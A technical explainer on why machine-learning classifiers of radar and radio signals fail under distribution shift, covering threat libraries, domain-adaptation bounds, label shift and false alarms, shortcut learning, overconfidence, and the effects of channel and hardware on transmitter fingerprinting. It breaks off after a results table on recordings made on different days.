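# Why signal classifiers fail on novel and changing threats, and how to test for it

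## What a signal classifier learns and what its test score assumes

A signal classifier is a model that assigns a sensor recording one label from a fixed list. The recording may come from a radio antenna, an imaging radar or a microphone, and the label may name a kind of radar, a drone's control link, one particular transmitter or a type of vehicle. Armed forces want these labels quickly because their response depends on them. For example, a radar warning receiver, the device in an aircraft that detects hostile radars, has to distinguish a radar searching the sky from one guiding a missile. For decades, engineers and intelligence analysts wrote the classification rules by hand. With machine learning, the rules are derived from labelled examples, and developers judge the result by a test score, usually the share of held-back examples that the model labels correctly. The value of that score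 depends on where the examples came from.

### From a radio pulse to a label

*BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a public data set in which one can follow a single pulse from start to finish. The team, from University College London, the Alan Turing Institute and the British defence laboratory Dstl, used twelve software-defined radios, which generate their waveforms in software and so can transmit almost any signal. A computer sends one of the radios a list of numbers describing a 50-microsecond pulse that sweeps from 2.43 to 2.47 GHz. The radio converts the numbers to a voltage and shifts it up to radio frequency, an amplifier strengthens it, and a dish antenna radiates it across a chamber whose walls absorb echoes.

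No two radios do this identically, even when they come from the same production batch, as these did. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026) lists the digital-to-analogue converter, mixers, oscillators and power amplifier as parts whose manufacturing tolerances affect the signal. White's team deliberately increased this effect by setting the radios' filters so narrow that both ends of the sweep fell outside the band the filters pass cleanly, where differences between units show most.

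Between transmitter and receiver lies the channel. *From Identification to Discovery* (2026) writes the received signal as

y(t) = h(t) ∗ Fᵢ(s(t)) + n(t)

Here s is the signal the designer intended, Fᵢ is the distortion that transmitter i adds, h describes the propagation path and n is noise. The sign ∗ stands for convolution, which here means that the receiver gets a sum of delayed and weakened copies of the transmission, one for each route it travels, such as a direct path and a bounce off a hangar. The formula has no separate term for the distortion that the receiver's antenna, amplifiers and filters add.

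The receiver in *BladeSEI* measures the incoming voltage 3.84 billion times a second. Digital processing then shifts the pulse down to frequencies around zero and reduces the rate to 120 million samples a second. Each sample is a pair of numbers, I and Q, which a receiver obtains by mixing the signal with a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency, as *HFEMCNet* (2026) explains. I and Q together give the signal's amplitude, √(I² + Q²), and its phase, the angle of the point (I, Q). A detector finds each pulse and stores 8,192 pairs for it. The pulse takes up about 6,000 of these, and the rest are noise from before and after it.

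These numbers are the classifier's input. White and colleagues stack I, Q and amplitude as three rows; *HFEMCNet* uses two rows, I and Q, with 128 columns for one public benchmark and 1,024 for another. A convolutional network slides short filters along the rows, and each filter produces a large value wherever the recording resembles its pattern. Later layers combine these values, and the last layer produces one score zₖ for each label k. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

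pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three labels into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the system reports the label with the largest value. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same three values, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The system has no output for "none of these". In *Applications of Machine Learning for Electronic Warfare Emitter Identification and Resource Management*, a review of work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Casterline, Watkins and colleagues (2022) point out that a network trained purely to classify can predict only the labels in its training data.

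Training begins with arbitrary filter values. For each example, the computer calculates a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct label. The loss is 0.41 if p is 0.665 and 2.41 if p is 0.090. The computer then adjusts all the filter values slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over the whole training set, up to 50 times in *BladeSEI*. Learning any pattern in the recordings that correlates with the label will lower the loss, so White and colleagues warn that a model may learn artefacts of the receiver or the recording session instead of the transmitter's own traits.

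The same scheme works for radar images and sound, with different inputs. An imaging radar combines echoes from many positions along a flight path into a picture of the ground, and the network slides two-dimensional filters over a cut-out around the target. A microphone produces a single row of pressure values, which engineers often convert to a spectrogram, a grid of the energy in each frequency band during each short slice of time. Radio recordings can take that form too. In *Approaching Domain Generalization with Embeddings for Robust Discrimination and Recognition*, Henneke and Kurth (2025) trained some networks on two rows of 16,384 I/Q values and others on a time-frequency version of such signals, arranged as two 128-by-128 grids.

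### The main classification tasks

A single burst of radio energy can have several correct labels, depending on the question.

Modulation recognition is the task of identifying how a transmitter varies its wave to carry information. The public RadioML2018 set, which Casterline and colleagues used, contains about 2.5 million synthetic examples of 24 modulation types. Knowing the modulation narrows down the possible sources but doesn't identify the source, because many devices use the same scheme.

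Emitter-type recognition goes further and identifies the radar model or communication protocol. Henneke and Kurth, of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, assembled recordings of 18 signal types, including Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and the control and video links of several drones. Specific emitter identification, also called radio-frequency fingerprinting, identifies the individual device that is transmitting. Haigh's lecture slides on machine learning for radio and radar, *Cognitive RF Systems* (2026), list it separately from ordinary classification. In radar imagery the usual task is target recognition, where the label names the vehicle, ship or aircraft that reflected the energy, which need not be transmitting.

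Information that is useful in one task can be a nuisance in another. Henneke and Kurth's Wi-Fi class pools bursts from seven transmitters, and a good protocol recogniser has to give all seven the same label despite their hardware differences. White's classifiers have to rely on such differences, because the twelve radios sent identical pulses, but the differences are small enough for noise to hide them. The classifiers were scored by macro-F1, which combines missed and false detections for each device and then averages over the devices. White's best network scored above 0.98 when signal power was about 300 times noise power (25 decibels), 0.57 on the sweeping pulse at ten times, and close to the guessing rate of one in twelve when the two were equal.

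### Matching against a threat library

Military receivers identified radars long before they contained neural networks. The older method uses a threat library, a stored list of known emitters and their signal parameters. USAFA ECE's *Reading — Electromagnetic Support*, a US Air Force Academy course text, explains the procedure. The receiver reduces each pulse to a pulse descriptor word, a short record of carrier frequency, pulse width, time and angle of arrival, power and similar measurements. Pulses from all radars in range arrive mixed together, so the processor first groups those with similar frequency, angle and width. Within a group, the gaps between arrival times give the pulse repetition interval, which the text treats as the most diagnostic value. If the radar's beam rotates, the time between its passes gives the scan rate. The processor then compares these values with the library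 and picks the entry that fits.

For instance, wide pulses at 0.5 GHz that arrive 5 milliseconds apart point to an early-warning radar. If the pulse interval of a 10 GHz radar drops from 1 millisecond to 0.1 while its power rises and its bearing holds steady, the radar has stopped searching and begun to track the aircraft.

In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) call this approach a "memory game". Analysts build the library from earlier encounters. A clear match identifies the radar, and signals with a partial match or none are filed for further analysis. The method therefore works only if somebody has observed the signal before, as Casterline and colleagues also note; a mode that a radar's operators have kept in reserve has no entry. Vedula and colleagues add that the data file carrying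 the library on an aircraft can record only the characteristics its designers provided for, so it cannot describe a threat that differs in some other respect.

Library designers decide in advance which measurements matter, whereas a network trained on I/Q samples forms its own features and can exploit properties that no pulse descriptor word records, such as the behaviour of a filter at the edge of its band. An analyst can read a library entry and correct one number in it, but a trained network is harder to interpret. To add a class to it, developers have to collect and label new examples and then retrain it, a process that Casterline and colleagues describe as lengthy.

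The two methods also handle unfamiliar signals differently. Library matching can return no match. A learned model, as Haigh notes, produces a prediction for every input, including inputs absent from its training data. But a library will still give a new radar an old entry's name if the radar's frequency and pulse interval fall within that entry's ranges. The methods also overlap, because developers train networks on pulse descriptor words too.

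### Training, testing and the i.i.d. assumption

Developers normally split their labelled data in two, a training set to fit the model and a test set to evaluate it. White and colleagues put 80 per cent of the pulses in the first and 20 per cent in the second, at random. The test score is an estimate of something nobody can measure directly, the expected error

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

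In this formula, x is a recording, y is its true label, f(x) is the classifier's answer, and D is the distribution from which recordings and labels are drawn. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so R(f) is the probability of error on the next recording from D. R(f) equals ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p(x, y) dx summed over all labels y, where p(x, y) is the joint probability of recordings and labels under D. Mistakes therefore count in proportion to how often D produces the recordings on which they occur.

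How close the test error comes to R(f) is a matter of arithmetic. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the standard result for a test set of m examples: with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ test error + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

*BladeSEI* has about 2,400 test pulses for each waveform. At 95 per cent confidence, that gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, and four times as many pulses would halve it. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses that the bound behind this margin holds for any model, learning algorithm and training set.

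The guarantee requires that the test examples played no part in building the model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that if developers evaluate many models on one test set and keep the best, that model's test error will understate its true error. *BladeSEI* is a mild case, because its training code keeps the version of the network with the lowest loss on the test pulses. With at most 50 versions to choose from, the guaranteed margin widens only from 2.8 to about 4.0 points.

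The other requirement, which is much harder to meet, is that the test examples are independent draws from D and that D is the distribution the classifier will face in use. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes the premise on which most of machine learning rests, that the training data and the data to be labelled later are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses "closed-world assumption" for the belief that training, test and run-time data all share one distribution.

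A random split almost guarantees that the premise holds for the test set. In *BladeSEI*, all the pulses from one radio for one waveform come from a single four-second recording, so for every test pulse the training set contains others from the same recording. The score above 0.98 is a sound estimate for that D, which covers one chamber, one session and one receiver channel. White and colleagues claim no more than this. They also recorded on three other receiver channels, on the following day, and after heating the radios on a 70 °C hot plate, but they leave testing whether a classifier carries over to these conditions to later work.

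### How the field can differ from the training data

Distribution shift means any difference between the training distribution, p, and the distribution in use, q. To sort the possibilities, it helps to split the joint probability of recording and label in the two ways that probability theory allows:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

The left-hand version describes how often each recording occurs and which label it should have, while the right-hand version describes how common each class is and what its recordings look like. In each classical kind of shift, one factor stays fixed and the other factor in the same version changes.

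**Covariate shift** changes the distribution of inputs but not the relation of input to label, so q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y | x) = p(y | x). Hodge and colleagues list sensor faults, unexpected weather and biased sampling among its causes. The software supplied with *BladeSEI* discards every pulse whose measured signal-to-noise ratio is below 31 decibels. Suppose that a developer trains on the remaining pulses unaltered, and that the fielded receiver keeps the weak ones too. Faint recordings, absent from training, are then common in the field, but the correct label for any given recording is the same as before because the discard rule depended only on the recording.

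**Label shift**, which González and colleagues call prior probability shift, changes how common each class is but not what each class looks like: q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y). Henneke and Kurth's collection has 50 bursts of nearly every signal type, but in a town, Wi-Fi bursts would far outnumber those from a drone's controller. If a burst's features are ten times as likely in a controller burst as in a Wi-Fi burst, the probability that the controller sent it is 91 per cent when the two are equally common, and 9 per cent when the controller sends one burst in a hundred.

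**Concept shift** changes the correct label for the same input, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a strict definition that also requires q(x) = p(x), and associates concept shift with classes whose meaning depends on a frame of reference. "Hostile" is such a class. If an adversary starts using an ally's radar model, a pulse train identical to last year's needs a new label.

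An **unseen class** is a kind of signal with no examples in the training data, so p(y) = 0 and q(y) > 0. It is formally an extreme case of label shift, but in practice it is a separate problem because p(x | y) for that class is unknown and the classifier has no output for it. Casterline and colleagues created this situation deliberately by training a network on 22 of the 24 modulations in RadioML2018 and withholding the other two, frequency modulation and 16QAM.

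Real changes seldom fit just one of these categories. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are inadequate assumptions for common tasks, and studies a model that combines them. A fielded receiver collects recordings without labels, so an engineer can observe that q(x) has changed but not which of the other factors stayed the same. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift.

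In device identification, the categories can overlap. In the signal formula, the channel h and the transmitter's distortion Fᵢ act on the pulse one after the other, and the receiver records only their combined effect. If a new channel weakens one end of the sweep just as the filter in radio 7 does, a pulse from radio 3 can look like one that radio 7 sent the day before. This changes both the recordings typical of radio 3 and the correct label for a recording of that shape.

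## Why low test error does not guarantee low error in the field

The 2.8-point margin for *BladeSEI* comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent draws from a single distribution. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes that the inequality does not hold across domains, so the usual error bound does not either. More test pulses from the same chamber would shrink the margin, but the error at an airfield would be as uncertain as before. Any estimate of that error requires some knowledge of how the airfield differs from the chamber.

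### A ceiling on error in a new domain

The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their "source" is the domain that supplied the labelled training data, and their "target" is the domain of use (not an object that a radar tracks). They consider a task with two labels, such as threat and harmless, and a set H of classifiers from which training selects one, for instance every possible setting of a network's filter values. Then for every classifier h in H,

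εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

Here εₜ(h) and εₛ(h) are the probabilities of error in the target and source domains. An ordinary test set estimates the source error well. The HΔH-divergence measures how far the two domains differ in the disagreements they produce between classifiers:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max | Pₛ(h ≠ h′) − Pₜ(h ≠ h′) |, over all pairs h, h′ in H

If two classifiers in H disagree on 2 per cent of source recordings and 42 per cent of target recordings, the divergence is at least 0.8 and adds at least 0.4 to the ceiling. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

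To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target exceeds their rate in the source by at most half the divergence. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

Estimating a divergence requires recordings from both domains but no class labels. An engineer marks every training recording 0 and every field recording 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the best available classifier errs on 10 per cent of each group, the simpler H-divergence that Ben-David and colleagues use in practice is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. If it can only guess, the divergence is 0. However, finding the best classifier is computationally intractable even for linear models, and a weaker one underestimates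 the divergence. The domains may therefore be far apart even if the trained classifier can't separate them.

Estimating λ is harder still. Suppose that two radios transmit equally often, and that a change in the channel swaps the shapes of their pulses from one day to the next. The unlabelled recordings from the two days have identical distributions, so the divergence is zero. Yet a classifier that was right about every pulse on the first day is wrong about every pulse on the second, and λ is 1. Without labels, nobody could tell this case from one in which nothing had changed. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that estimating λ requires labelled target data, and that anyone with enough of it could train on it directly. They treat λ as negligible in their own experiments, on customer reviews, because words of praise mean much the same whatever the product. An engineer who wants to neglect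 λ for radio transmitters needs a comparable argument from physics.

Later theory has not removed the problem. According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), researchers often assume that λ is tiny, but an earlier experiment found it much higher on features trained to look alike in both domains than on those of a standard pre-trained network. Making the domains look alike can thus lower the divergence while raising λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes from the bound itself that a smaller divergence may not help if no classifier does well in both domains. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to derive bounds without λ by replacing it with the error that one domain's correct labelling rule makes in the other, but that error also depends on the target labels.

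Even if every term were known, the bound would give only an upper limit on error in the field, not an estimate of it. Half the divergence can reach 1 by itself, and the bound then allows any error rate up to 100 per cent. The divergence also depends on the worst pair of classifiers in H, even if training would never produce that pair. A new receiver with a slightly different noise floor might make two sets of recordings easy to tell apart without changing any labels.

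To compare their theory with measured error, Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews of one kind of product, then tested them on reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance from clothing was by itself well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss, and they warn that their calculated curves are not numerical proxies for the true error. Training on more distant products did, however, give higher error on clothing. The estimated distance is therefore more useful for ranking training sets than for predicting an error rate in the field.

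Their theory also implies a limit to how much a large archive of old recordings can help. For a classifier and a divergence similar to those in the review experiments, they calculate that with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples, the bound is tightest when the developer ignores all the source data, however much there is.

### Reweighting the training data

If the training data include every condition of use but in the wrong proportions, an exact correction exists. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by

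w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y)

where p is the training distribution and q the distribution in use, as before. Multiplying p by q/p gives q, so the weighted average over the training distribution equals the expected loss in the field. Suppose that weak pulses make up 5 per cent of the training and test data but half of what the fielded receiver collects, and that a classifier errs on 20 per cent of weak pulses and 1 per cent of strong ones. Its unweighted test error is 1.95 per cent. With a weight of 10 on each weak pulse and 0.53 on each strong one, the figure becomes 10.5 per cent, which is the true error in the field.

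The correction fails for cases missing from the training data, because there are no examples to weight. The *BladeSEI* software creates such a gap by dropping pulses below 31 decibels. If the developer in the example had similarly discarded every weak pulse, the weighted error would be 0.5 per cent, the contribution of the strong half, whether the classifier misread a tenth of the weak pulses or all of them. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that when the field contains cases that the training distribution never produces, the weighted loss is lower than the true expected loss for every classifier, provided that the loss is always positive, as −ln p is in practice.

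Fang and colleagues illustrate this with points of two colours spread over four squares, where the training data cover only the two squares on the left. Importance weighting succeeded on one version of the task and failed completely on another. A boundary learned on the left works on the right only if the colours there follow the same pattern, and engineers cannot tell from the training data whether they do. Engineers also cannot easily detect such a gap. Fang and colleagues note that the usual statistical tests for a difference between two samples show that a shift has occurred, but not whether the field contains cases entirely outside the training distribution. Their remedy is to add labelled field examples from the uncovered region directly to the training set, which is possible only if someone has collected and labelled them.

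Importance weighting can also lose its effect in large networks. A network with enough capacity can drive the loss on every training example close to zero, and multiplying those losses by weights then changes very little. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication using two-dimensional toy data and a standard set of photographs, supports earlier findings that weighting matters mainly early in training. Penalising large filter values restored some of the effect, but only when the training classes were balanced. This is modest evidence against relying on weights alone to correct a deep classifier for dataset shift.

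### When threats are rare

Label shift is a change in how common each class is, while the signals within each class look the same as before. It can make a good classifier's alarms mostly false. Take a classifier that detects 95 per cent of threat signals and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a test set of 10,000 signals, of which 10 per cent are threats, it raises 950 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 91 per cent of its alarms are real. On a patrol where threats make up 0.1 per cent of signals, 10,000 signals contain only ten threats. The classifier detects 9.5 of them on average and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real.

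In general, with detection rate d, false-alarm rate a and threats forming a share π of all signals,

share of alarms that are real = dπ / (dπ + a(1 − π))

The classifier's overall error falls from 1.4 per cent in the test to 1.0 per cent on the patrol, because harmless signals are easier for it to classify and are more common on the patrol. A ceiling on overall error, such as the one Ben-David and colleagues derived, therefore does not rule out this failure. For 91 per cent of alarms to still be real on the patrol, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.009 per cent, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless signals.

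Both classes appear in the training data, so importance weighting applies here in principle, with a weight of 0.01 on threats and 1.11 on harmless signals. The corrected classifier would raise far fewer false alarms but miss more threats. Choosing the weights requires estimating how common threats will be, and peacetime recordings may be a poor guide. A crew may accept ten false alarms for each real one if they respond to an alarm by glancing at a display, but not if they respond by firing a weapon.

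The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the false-alarm rate will stay at 1 per cent on patrol. If the harmless signals there include kinds that the test set lacked, there will be covariate shift as well as label shift, and the false-alarm rate may rise.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change.

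Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate shortcut learning with small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple three-layer network easily classified new pictures arranged in the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer went with shape, because it had relied on position. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and a random test split cannot distinguish between them. The architecture also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

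The bound of Ben-David and colleagues accounts for this case. A classifier that goes by shape is right in both domains, so λ is zero. But the training data give no basis for choosing it over the position rule, because the two rules agree on every training picture. They disagree on half of the new pictures, which makes the divergence at least 1 and the ceiling on error there at least 50 per cent.

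In one real case, a classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appears on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, it could predict reasonably well just by knowing the hospital. A classifier trained on transmitter recordings can make a similar mistake. *BladeSEI* has only one short recording of each radio, so any peculiarity of that recording, such as the radio's temperature at the time, could identify the radio on both sides of the random train-test split.

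A larger data set does not necessarily help. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large data sets contain systematic biases, and another hour of recording in the same session would preserve any accidental link between session and label. The usual training loss also adds to the problem. It falls close to zero once one simple feature separates the classes, so further training does little to make the classifier use other features.

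Geirhos and colleagues accept that what counts as a shortcut depends partly on the intended use. A radar's usual frequency is a legitimate clue to its identity, and threat libraries have always relied on it, but it becomes a shortcut once the classifier has to recognise the radar after its operators have changed frequency. Developers therefore have to decide which features should remain reliable in the field, then test on data in which the other features no longer correlate with the label.

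### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways. This suggests that biased data is not the whole explanation. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-back data. Such models may behave quite differently elsewhere, and the procedure cannot choose the one that will do best.

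Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Values of β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days, and β = 0.7 with D = 2, both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model, infections peak at about 30 per cent of the population in the 10-day case and 4.5 per cent in the 2-day case. The early data do not determine the peak, so the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure starts.

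To see whether deep networks behave similarly, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photographs 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the other random parts of training. They also took a larger model, BiT, which had already been trained on about 300 million other images, and adapted it to the same task 30 times from one starting point. They then tested all the networks on distorted copies of the test photographs. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

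| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |

The 50 ResNets had almost the same accuracy on unaltered photographs. On pixelated ones their accuracies varied about 20 times as much, and a network's accuracy on unaltered photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on distorted ones. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet's accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation between networks was 2.4 points, so most of the loss was common to all of them. Even if a developer could identify the best seed, using it would recover only a small part of the loss. The larger model lost much less accuracy, but its networks still differed far more on distorted photographs than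 on unaltered ones.

A medical example is closer to a change of sensor. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again differing only in their random starting values, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set. The match between predicted probability and actual frequency of disease was nearly the same for two of the versions on the four familiar cameras, but clearly different on the new one. The new-camera test used only 287 images, but chance would not readily explain the larger variation in accuracy (p = 0.007).

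A field trial tests one trained network. If the developer retrains it, even with the same code and data, the new version may match the old one's test score but respond differently to an unfamiliar receiver.

### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common kind of network can become more confident when it receives an input unlike its training data, so its stated probabilities may not warn the operator. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the label scores are linear functions of the input.

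As the factor α multiplying a recording grows, the input eventually stays within one region, where the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to α. Multiplying the scores 2, 1 and 0 by ten, for example, raises the top label's softmax probability from 0.665 to 0.99995. For almost every starting input, this probability approaches 1 as α increases. Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, does not prevent this.

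Raising a receiver's gain multiplies an I/Q recording by a constant in this way. But a receiver can only record values up to a maximum, and developers can rescale every recording to the same power. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to bounded inputs, so their measurements on ordinary images are more relevant in practice. A network trained on handwritten digits gave its top label an average probability of 99 per cent on new digits, 82 per cent on handwritten letters, 65 per cent on pictures of clothing and 46 per cent on noise. A network trained on ten classes of colour photographs averaged 95 per cent on new photographs of those classes, 80 per cent on house numbers and 83 per cent on noise.

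Confidence did fall on unfamiliar images, but often not by much. Of the unfamiliar images shown to the digit network, it was most confident on letters, which look most like digits. A new mode of a known radar is likely to resemble the classifier's training signals, as letters resemble digits, rather than look like noise. When Hein and colleagues trained the colour-photograph network with a penalty for confident answers on noise, and on the variations of it that drew the most confidence, its average confidence on noise fell to 10 per cent, an even split among ten labels. But its average confidence on photographs from a related collection with other classes stayed at 76 per cent.

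Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, across eight image and text data sets, predictions tended to move towards one constant output as inputs became less like the training data. For a classifier, this output is roughly the frequency of each class in the training data, which is the best answer a model can give without seeing the input. They attribute the effect to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs match the learned filters less well and produce weaker signals, so the network's fixed offsets largely determine the output. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to deceive the network, and they do not claim to know in general when the effect will occur.

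The two findings are compatible because Hein's theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues studied rotation, noise and changes of style, which alter an input's pattern more than its size. A network can also tend towards a cautious answer without reaching it, as the 80 per cent on house numbers shows.

Recent work still treats the problem as open. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects researchers' warnings, from 2016 onwards, against treating softmax output as a measure of a model's confidence, and *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) compares eight remedies, two of them from Hein and colleagues. Two studies of models that label linked items, such as papers that cite one another, reached different results. *CGRL* (2026) found that ordinary softmax outputs clustered at high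 confidence on data with covariate shift, whereas *When LLMs meet open-world graph learning* (2025) found that its own model was noticeably less certain about items outside the training distribution. Both are side results from papers that propose new methods, and they provide little evidence about radio or radar.

The cautious behaviour that Kang and colleagues describe could still mislead the operator of a threat classifier. If 90 per cent of the training signals were harmless, the network would revert to a constant 90 per cent probability of "harmless" on unfamiliar signals. An operator who saw that figure for an unknown missile radar would have no reason to suspect that it reflected the mix of training signals rather than the radar's signal.

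## Changes in the radio channel and the hardware

Engineers have measured the effect of changed conditions most thoroughly in specific emitter identification, where each label corresponds to one transmitter. *The Chronicles of Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (Aziz, Huso and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to early work on identifying radars. Many recent experiments use Wi-Fi devices and software-defined radios instead, because a laboratory can buy twenty similar units and record them for as long as needed. The differences between such units are tiny, so any other difference between recordings can easily outweigh them.

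### What the receiver records

The earlier formula for a received pulse left out the receiver. With the receiver included, the recording is

y(t) = Gⱼ( h(t) ∗ Fᵢ(s(t)) + n(t) )

where Gⱼ is the distortion that receiver j adds. As before, s is the intended signal, Fᵢ the distortion from transmitter i, h the channel and n the noise. A fingerprint classifier should depend on Fᵢ alone.

*Wireless Fingerprinting via Deep Learning* (Cekic, Gopalakrishnan and Madhow, 2020) describes what goes into Fᵢ. The transmitter's I and Q paths may differ slightly in gain, or their carriers may not be exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. The steps of the digital-to-analogue converter are uneven. The power amplifier saturates at high input, and engineers often approximate this saturation with a polynomial a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ whose coefficients vary from unit to unit.

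The receiver has similar flaws, and they mix with the transmitter's. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) writes this out for a Wi-Fi signal:

y[n] = η exp(−jθₙ) r[n] + κ exp(jθₙ) r̄[n] + w[n]

Here r[n] is the transmitted signal after passing through both radios' filters and the propagation path, r̄[n] is its complex conjugate, which the I/Q imbalance adds as a mirror image, and w[n] is noise. The angle θₙ grows at a rate proportional to the difference between the two oscillators' frequencies. For small imbalances, κ is roughly the sum of the transmitter's and receiver's imbalances. A single recording therefore reveals the frequency difference and the combined imbalance, but not each radio's contribution.

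Suppose the oscillator in radio 7 runs 3 parts per million fast and the one in radio 9 runs 5 parts per million fast. During training, a receiver that runs 1 part per million fast records offsets of 2 and 4. A replacement receiver that runs 1 part per million slow records an offset of 4 for radio 7, the same offset that radio 9 had during training.

During one recording session, each radio's frequency offset and channel stay almost constant. Both affect the signal much more than the hardware flaws do, so a network can learn to predict the label from either one instead of from the flaws.

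Cekic and colleagues demonstrated this by changing one factor at a time. They started with recordings of 19 commercial Wi-Fi devices, made indoors without channel distortion, and used only the preamble, the known sequence that opens each packet. Their network identified 99.6 per cent of these packets correctly. They then simulated a day of recording by giving each device its own frequency offset, the same for all its packets, and drew new offsets for the test day. Accuracy was 94.2 per cent on the training data and 9.7 per cent on the new day. When they varied simulated echoes instead of the offset, accuracy fell from 98 per cent on the same day to 5.8 per cent on another, close to the 5.3 per cent that guessing would give.

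The hardware flaws in these recordings were the same on both emulated days, so a classifier that relied on them would have kept its accuracy. When both factors varied, accuracy stayed at chance even with 20 emulated days of training data, unless the team also changed the training method or corrected the signals. But the emulation is harsher than many real deployments, because Cekic and colleagues drew each day's offsets at random from the full range the Wi-Fi standard allows, whereas real oscillators drift by a few parts per million per degree of temperature.

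### The same radios on a different day

Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues (2020), in *Exposing the Fingerprint*, made the same comparison with real recordings. They used 20 software-defined radios, 13 of one model and 7 of another, all with the same type of radio-frequency board. Every radio sent the same Wi-Fi frame repeatedly to one receiver. They recorded the signal at several stages of the receiver's processing, including after equalisation. In this step, a Wi-Fi receiver estimates the channel from a known sequence in the frame and tries to undo its effect. The networks labelled slices of 288 I/Q samples.

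In one arrangement, each radio had its own antenna on the ceiling of a large laboratory where people moved about. In another, all 20 radios transmitted in turn through a single antenna, so they shared one path to the receiver. In a third, the team connected each radio in turn to the receiver with the same cable and attenuator, which removes echoes. The table gives the per-slice accuracy in per cent for equalised signals, and includes results on Wi-Fi recordings from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

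| Recording | Test on the training day | Test on another day | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 radios, separate antennas | close to 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 radios, one shared antenna | 83.5 | 8.7 | 5 |
| 20 radios, cable | 87.4 | 29.7 | 5 |
| DARPA Wi-Fi, equalised | 30.8 | 17.5 | 1 and 2 |
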